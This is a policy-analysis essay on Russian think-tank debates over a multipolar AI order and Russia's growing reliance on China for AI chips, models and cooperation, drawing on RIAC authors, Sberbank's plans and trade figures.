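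He sorts countries into several categories that do not follow the sides of the US–China race. China shares a category with Singapore, while the two Western powers are in separate ones. He considers this fragmentation a "new normal" and recommends that groups of countries harmonise technical standards among themselves instead of waiting for a global agreement.

But Tamarovich also describes the obstacle more plainly than any other RIAC author. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The New Delhi declaration, endorsed by 91 countries including Russia, the United States and China, includes no money, shared computing capacity or binding standards. He writes that countries of the Global South have ambition but lack models, computing power, skilled people and reliable energy.

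The BRICS group, which includes Russia, China and India, is an obvious candidate for the kind of coalition he recommends. Its leaders issued a statement on global AI governance at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, giving the UN the central role. The statement commits members to very little, and common rules would be hard to write because China trains leading models while India, in Tamarovich's account, adapts other people's. Alexander Ignatov (2026), of the Russian presidential academy RANEPA, has compared the members' conditions for developing AI and their international AI policies. Such comparisons are a necessary first step, and the group has not got much further.

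RIAC's site also carries Timofei Bordachev's foreword to *Rewiring*, a study of AI and power in world politics by young Russian and Chinese authors. The foreword is reprinted from the Valdai Club, where Bordachev is a programme director. Bordachev, Sytnik and colleagues examine how AI affects the power of states, but Bordachev does not estimate in the foreword how many centres of power might result. He claims that the study, unlike virtually everything else on the subject, is free of corporate and state propaganda.

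### Russia's seat at the table

Diplomacy in 2026 has mostly followed the race view. In May the United States and China agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which does not include Russia. If the two countries settle questions of AI safety or military use between themselves, other governments will have to accept the results, whatever regulatory philosophy they prefer.

In November there were reports of three-way talks on AI and nuclear weapons. Such talks are perhaps better news for a multipolar order on nuclear questions, but Moscow's claim to take part comes from its warheads. Russia's participation would be evidence that it remains a nuclear power, but wouldn't show whether there is a third AI power.

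Speaking for the Russian Foreign Ministry in July, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called it worrying that the United States and China hold 90 percent of AI capacity. He told TASS that under such conditions it is extremely difficult to speak of building an equal and comprehensive system of international cooperation, according to RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026). Tamarovich had used the same figure in the spring, speaking only for himself.

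By October Alimov's emphasis had changed. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he blamed Washington's drive to "win the AI race" for concentrating technology in a narrow circle of states and corporations and for widening the digital divide. He didn't mention China. If the problem is that two countries hold 90 percent, Chinese data centres contribute to it too, and a diplomat who objects only to the American share is objecting more to American power than to concentration.

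### Sceptics outside Russia

Analysts elsewhere also doubt that AI competition is a single race, for reasons that have little to do with a fairer world order. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian policy analysis, argues that states are in two distinct contests, with different rules and different strategies for winning. Much depends on whether the companies with the leading models can stop rivals from copying them more cheaply. A country could do well in one contest while losing the other, which a single ranking of the United States and China would hide.

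*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, comes very close to Tamarovich's wording. But it advises companies that those which learn to work under many sets of rules will shape the future of AI. Tamarovich writes about what governments should do, and hopes that countries outside the leading pair will gain from acting together. The American paper also separates rules for the use of AI from control of infrastructure such as chips and data centres, and describes only the rules as fragmented. RIAC's authors would do well to make the same distinction.

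The article *AI regulation* treats regulation as a strategic game between governments. It argues that neither the United States nor the European Union will manage to impose its rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake to let them. The likely result is fragmentation with occasional cooperation. Some governments may even accept worse AI models at home to strengthen their relative position. In this account, plurality comes from rivalry and has drawbacks, whereas the Russian doctrine presents it as a matter of equality and mutual respect.

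### What would count against multipolarity

The council's AI texts follow official usage in treating multipolarity as both a fact and an aim. RIAC sums up Trenin's 2026 proposal by saying that a coalition around Russia and China could "bring closer a more balanced and equitable world order", which implies that this order does not yet exist. In this sense multipolarity is a goal, so figures about computing power can show how far away it is but cannot refute it.

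The forecast of a multipolar technology order can be tested if its supporters specify what they expect. The demanding version is that several countries or groups will be able to build advanced AI without permission from Washington or Beijing. That would be wrong if the United States and China still held about 90 percent of computing capacity in 2030 and the best models from everywhere else still ran on chips that one of the two could withhold. A leading model from a third country, trained on hardware that neither could cut off, would be strong evidence for it. Tamarovich's Indian example, Sarvam, is far from meeting that standard. He describes it as an adaptation of an open model from the French company Mistral, so it isn't based on an American or Chinese model, but Mistral trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia.

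A milder version of the multipolar thesis predicts only that countries will regulate AI in different ways. The evidence supports it well, as do the analysts in New York and the scholars who used a game model. It would be wrong if most governments copied a single framework, or if Washington and Beijing agreed on standards that everyone else then adopted. Neither looks close to happening. The danger is that an author proves the milder version and then writes as if the more demanding one had come true.

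Tamarovich argues that how well a country integrates AI into its institutions and economy matters more than who develops the most advanced model. By that measure, dozens of countries could succeed. Karelov would have answered that a country running its ministries on someone else's AI is what he meant by a neocolony. The two disagree about whether using a technology well gives a state any power over those who make it. The answer probably depends on how easily the makers can take it back. An open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded is much harder to withdraw than access to a foreign company's cloud service.

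Nikolai Markotkin, another contributor to Working Paper 44, argued in a 2020 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment that Moscow had "no chance" of catching up with Washington and Beijing even if AI became its highest priority, but could become a serious player and a local leader in certain areas. In that position, Russia could count as a centre of power by Tamarovich's measure, but by Karelov's it would still depend on one of the two leaders.

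## How far Russia should rely on China for AI

Western sanctions stop Russia from buying advanced American chips, so if it has to depend on one of the two leading powers, it will be China. The RIAC authors who write about the partnership with China all want to keep or deepen it. They differ on how close it should be, and few ask what Russia would do if China stopped selling to it.

### Trenin's coalition

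Dmitri Trenin proposed the closest form of partnership in two articles in the spring of 2026, soon after he became the council's president. In April he wrote that Russia and China "could form the core of a new type of coalition", better able to counter hegemonic powers and attractive to other states. He ruled out a military alliance as neither feasible nor really necessary. The article contains little about technology. He wanted specialists from both countries to study the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East together to help their defence industries. He also wrote that a common approach to nuclear deterrence should take into account military AI, drones, robotics and quantum computing, among other things.

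In May, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, Trenin went further and called for a "political, financial, economic, and technological coalition" that would coordinate on everything from geopolitics to AI and space. He doesn't say who would supply the chips, whose models the members would use or what Russia would contribute. His main argument is that Russia and China would each lose by bargaining with Washington separately. Yet that same month Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington that leaves Russia out.

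### Kolonin on what Russia could offer

Anton Kolonin, a research scientist at Novosibirsk State University and a RIAC expert, wrote *Much potential to be tapped in AI cooperation* (2025) for a Chinese state newspaper. He sees Russia and China's dependence on other countries for much of their hardware as a reason to work together on semiconductors. He also writes that Russia could provide energy and nuclear technology to meet AI's growing demand for power.

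He also proposes a different kind of AI. He argues that large language models use a lot of energy, need people to check their output, and require expensive retraining to take in new information. Russian institutes could combine them with symbolic AI, which reasons by explicit logical rules, and with probabilistic reasoning over stored networks of facts. He wants countries that seek a fair world order to work together, for instance within BRICS, on rules for AI and for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He mentions an Indian-Chinese-Russian committee that has begun a joint strategy.

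The shared dependence is less equal than Kolonin suggests, because Chinese companies make AI chips, though too few, and Russia has no comparable producer. His hybrid models would offer a way out if they delivered good AI with little hardware, but they are still a research programme. Energy also gives Russia less bargaining power than it seems to. China stopped importing Russian electricity in January 2026, when it became more expensive than Chinese power for the first time, according to *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026), an American study funded by US European Command.

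### Sovereignty as self-reliance

Zinovieva and Bai, both of the Moscow diplomatic university MGIMO, compare how Russia and China pursue digital sovereignty. China began in the late 1990s with the Great Firewall, which filters foreign internet content, and has since concentrated on breakthrough technologies and the economic value of data. Russia put more of its effort into diplomacy and has promoted state sovereignty over information technology at the UN since 1998. It left Western platforms alone for a long time and banned several only in 2022. Both governments now control online content and support national platforms.

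By their demanding definition, digital sovereignty "means self-reliance, including in the hardware base of modern digital technology", which they say includes chips and microprocessors. They allow for "manageable openness", in which a country cooperates with others but stays independent. They write that sanctions have made the Russian IT sector less dependent on foreign technology, but their example is two Russian online-course platforms that replaced the American site Coursera, and a course website is much easier to replace than a GPU. A country that gets its AI hardware from China isn't digitally sovereign by their definition, yet they describe Russian policy as largely focused on cooperation with China and don't discuss the problem.

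### The policy brief and its footnotes

In their 2024 brief for the council, Melnikova and Nechaeva are more sober. They write that the potential of Russian-Chinese cooperation in technology "remains untouched", and blame a "vicious circle". Russian companies need guaranteed foreign buyers before they can expand high-tech production. China can't promise steady demand for their narrow range of products, so production stays small. Beijing is also unwilling to build expensive high-tech plants in Russia.

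Their footnotes give a less optimistic picture of the partnership than their text. They name growing interest in exchanging sensitive technologies as a main influence on the partnership, but the footnote cites a report that China had banned exports of its own processors to Russia. They also mention effective formats for joint projects, but cite an article on whether Russia had lost its place in a joint airliner programme.

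They also say that Chinese exports to Russia significantly exceed imports, which appears to be wrong. Lukonin (2023), in *Russia-China Relations*, puts China's exports to Russia in 2022 at $76 billion and its imports from Russia at $114.5 billion. With the brief's growth rates for 2023 (46.9 percent for exports and 12.7 percent for imports), these would rise to about $112 billion and $129 billion, so Russia still sold more to China than it bought.

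Russia and China sell each other very different goods. In 2021 mineral products, mostly fuel, made up 74 percent of Russia's exports to China. Machinery, equipment and vehicles made up about 3 percent of those exports, but 61 percent of Russia's imports from China. China also accounts for about a fifth of Russia's foreign trade, while Russia accounts for about 3 percent of China's. Lukonin, later an academic editor of the brief, expected Chinese suppliers to have a near-monopoly in the markets that Western companies had left.

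None of these RIAC texts warns outright against depending on China for AI. Melnikova and Nechaeva come closest when they recommend a flexible alliance and more economic partners, "above all" India. But they concede that no other friendly country could replace Chinese goods, and they advise Russian negotiators not to emphasise the risks of interdependence when talking to China. Other RIAC authors may be following the same advice in print, so they could see a danger without mentioning it.

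### India as a second partner

The technology chapter of *Toward More Balanced Russia–India Economic Relations*, the council's 2026 report with Gateway House, finds that the AI boom has "failed to invigorate cooperation" between Russia and India (Danilin, Kulik et al., 2026). Indian specialists mostly work on projects led by Western multinationals or apply mature Western technology to business needs. Russian companies such as Yandex and Sberbank have advanced products of their own, but they can't afford to invest in Indian start-ups, research and training on the American scale. Indian companies find it more convenient to work with the United States. Sanctions and each government's wish for its own technology also get in the way.

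The paper nevertheless argues that AI could change Russia's relationship with India, because venture capital is pouring into India and the market is open to newcomers. It names Sberbank's IT centre in Bengaluru, set up in 2023, as the one notable Russian presence and says its results have yet to be assessed. India might give Russian developers customers and colleagues, but it could hardly replace China as a supplier, since it doesn't make advanced AI chips and its own industry relies on Western technology.

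### What came of Putin's instruction

The official attempt to work with China on AI has run mainly through Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat model.

- **December 2024.** Putin told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research and development, and perhaps to publish an international journal on the findings, according to Konstantinovsky (2025), in *China-Russia Relations*.
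- **Early 2025.** Sberbank announced plans for joint projects with Chinese researchers. Bryanski, in *Russia’s Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward*, a Reuters report, noted that the two countries had long talked about such cooperation and that the public knew little about its depth or scope.
- **September 2025.** Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said that the bank had signed several memoranda and planned to propose joint institutes and laboratories, China Daily reported.
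- **April 2026.** Moscow State University created a closed AI hub around Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova. Hamilton and Stent mention plans for joint laboratories with a Russian-Chinese university in Shenzhen.
- **May 2026.** Putin and Xi Jinping issued a declaration in Beijing that called for closer work on AI, including in defence and open-source software.
- **July 2026.** Vedyakhin named three areas in which talks had reached the stage of concrete projects: dual degrees for AI engineers, common approaches to AI standards, and technology for cybersecurity and smart cities. AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026), a notice from the Russian developers' association whose supervisory board he chairs, names no joint model, working laboratory or budget.

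This is a thin result for nineteen months, though military work may have gone further in secret. Hamilton and Stent doubt that it amounts to joint development. They see Russia scrambling for Chinese know-how, and expect Chinese companies to acquire particular skills or intellectual property and then continue alone. Their study had an American military sponsor, which gives them some reason to stress friction between Moscow and Beijing, but the public record fits their account.

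Diplomacy has moved faster. Prensa Latina's *Russia and China want to cooperate in AI and aviation electronics* reports that in December 2025 the Chinese ambassador to Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, invited Russia to take an active part in creating a global AI cooperation organisation. The May declaration backed the proposal, which is close to the joint governance Kolonin wants and requires little of Moscow. The ambassador also offered cooperation on chip design, semiconductor materials and manufacturing equipment, which would help Russia much more if it happened.

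Earlier AI cooperation between Russia and China also fell short of what was announced. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 296 English-language AI papers by Russian and Chinese co-authors from 2010 to 2019. They made up about 2 percent of Russia's output and less than 0.1 percent of China's. Private AI investment between the two countries totalled $879 million from 2016 to 2019, and over a slightly longer period most of the money went from Russia to China. At the time the United States was still the main destination for Russian AI investment.

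Since then, the war and sanctions have closed off most Western alternatives, and Russia's trade in goods with China has grown greatly. Hamilton and Stent report that China exported more than 550 times as much chipmaking machinery to Russia in 2024 and 2025 combined as in 2021, though the 2021 figure was evidently tiny. Russia now buys a lot of technology from China, but there is little sign that the two countries develop much of it together.

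### Russia's computing power

According to Russia's AI strategy, revised in February 2024, the country's supercomputers had a combined power of 0.073 exaflops in 2022, and the target for 2030 is one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second). A Chinese government plan from October 2023 set a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. The Chinese figure covers many more kinds of data centre, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap would still be very large after any adjustment. Hamilton and Stent cite a Stanford University index that ranks Russia's AI ecosystem 28th in the world.

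Comparable figures for investment are harder to establish, probably because state banks and state funds pay for so much of the Russian work. Gateway House counted 38 Russian AI companies in August 2026 and noted the effects of sanctions and of specialists leaving the country. According to *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026), only Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS lead the development of large models. All four depend on the state's licences, contracts and goodwill. Putin said in May that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models, but France and others can too.

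### The queue for Huawei's chips

During Putin's visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said on Russian television that the bank hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but he didn't say which. Bryanski reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the best Chinese candidate, Huawei's Ascend 950, which is still weaker than Nvidia's H200. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of one version in 2026, but SMIC, which manufactures them, loses many to defects. A foreign bank under sanctions is unlikely to get chips ahead of the Chinese buyers.

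The state bank VTB has begun to use Chinese GPUs, according to Hamilton and Stent. But to switch to Chinese chips, Russian developers would also have to adapt their software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has become the industry standard, and Vedyakhin told Reuters that any alternative chip would struggle to set a new one (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*).

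### Chinese models on Russian servers

Chinese models are much easier to get. DeepSeek has become the most popular large language model in Russia, and Russian companies are quickly adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap and can run on Russian infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026).

Russia's first comprehensive AI law, in force since 1 September 2026, leaves room for some reliance on foreign AI. It offers state support to developers of large models that meet its rules on Russian ownership, data storage and "traditional" values, but it doesn't require every organisation to use their products. Izvestia reported from the final text of the bill that foreign AI already used in sensitive areas can stay until 2032 if the data remain in Russia. Such a long transition suggests that the government lacks confidence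 in Russian models.

Meanwhile, Moscow is promoting "sovereign AI" to other countries, which the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes as an attempt to export Russia's own system of state control. Vedyakhin told Reuters that the product would at first be slower and "not as smart as" American models or DeepSeek, but would fit the buyer's values. If Gref gets his chips, a country that buys this AI to escape foreign control will depend on Sberbank and, through it, on a Chinese chipmaker.

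### A new supplier is still a supplier

Technological sovereignty requires a country to do without suppliers who could cut it off. Western suppliers have already cut Russia off, and Chinese companies have taken over much of their role. Hamilton and Stent argue that the Kremlin has replaced dependence on the West with dependence on China and is now extending it to AI. FIIA's *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (2026), a Finnish policy brief, finds that Russia's digital infrastructure increasingly depends on foreign supply chains that run largely through China. Some officials in Moscow appear to share the worry. Hamilton and Stent interpret a warning about "platform colonialism" by Maxim Oreshkin, a senior economic official, as referring to China as well as the West.

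Defenders of the partnership can answer that some suppliers are riskier than others. Beijing hasn't joined the sanctions and doesn't want Russia to lose its war, while Washington intends Russia to go without advanced chips. That is a good reason to prefer China, but supplies could stop even if Beijing stayed friendly. In the first half of 2024, Chinese exports to Russia of goods with military uses fell steeply after the US Treasury had threatened to punish foreign firms that supported Russia's defence industry. American pressure on Chinese suppliers could also reduce Russia's supply of AI chips, especially as SMIC makes Huawei's processors on Dutch machines that Congress wants to keep out of China.

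Open-weight models are the best answer to the objection that using Chinese AI makes Russia dependent on China, because a Russian company can download a model, train it further on Russian data and keep using it whatever the Chinese government does. For ordinary work in offices and ministries, this gives users most of the independence they need and costs far less than building a comparable model.

But the company has no right to the next version. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones, according to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, attributes the discussion to concern about what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Later that month TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls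 on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) described wider proposals. Meinhardt and Nong had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Beijing's support for open-weight models might not last.

There are reasons to expect Chinese models to remain open. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, intends to keep releasing its weights, and Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. If Beijing did close access, Russian users would keep the models they had but fall behind as fast as the rest of the world advanced. Vedyakhin concluded in July that Russian developers had been right to train their own models from scratch. Doing so would protect Russia against the loss of Chinese models but require more chips.

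That reply doesn't solve the hardware problem. Even a downloaded model needs chips to run, and training a successor takes far more of them. Vedyakhin argues that models have reached a "saturation point" in size and that compact, specialised ones are the next step. He is probably right about uses like a bank's credit scoring, and Russia could do much of this work with modest hardware. But ByteDance's order suggests that the leading Chinese companies expect to need much more computing power than that. Sberbank has also bought a stake in Element, a large Russian electronics producer, and Bryanski writes that this may reduce reliance on imports. But China has spent far more money on the problem and still can't make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, so a Russian equivalent is many years away at best.
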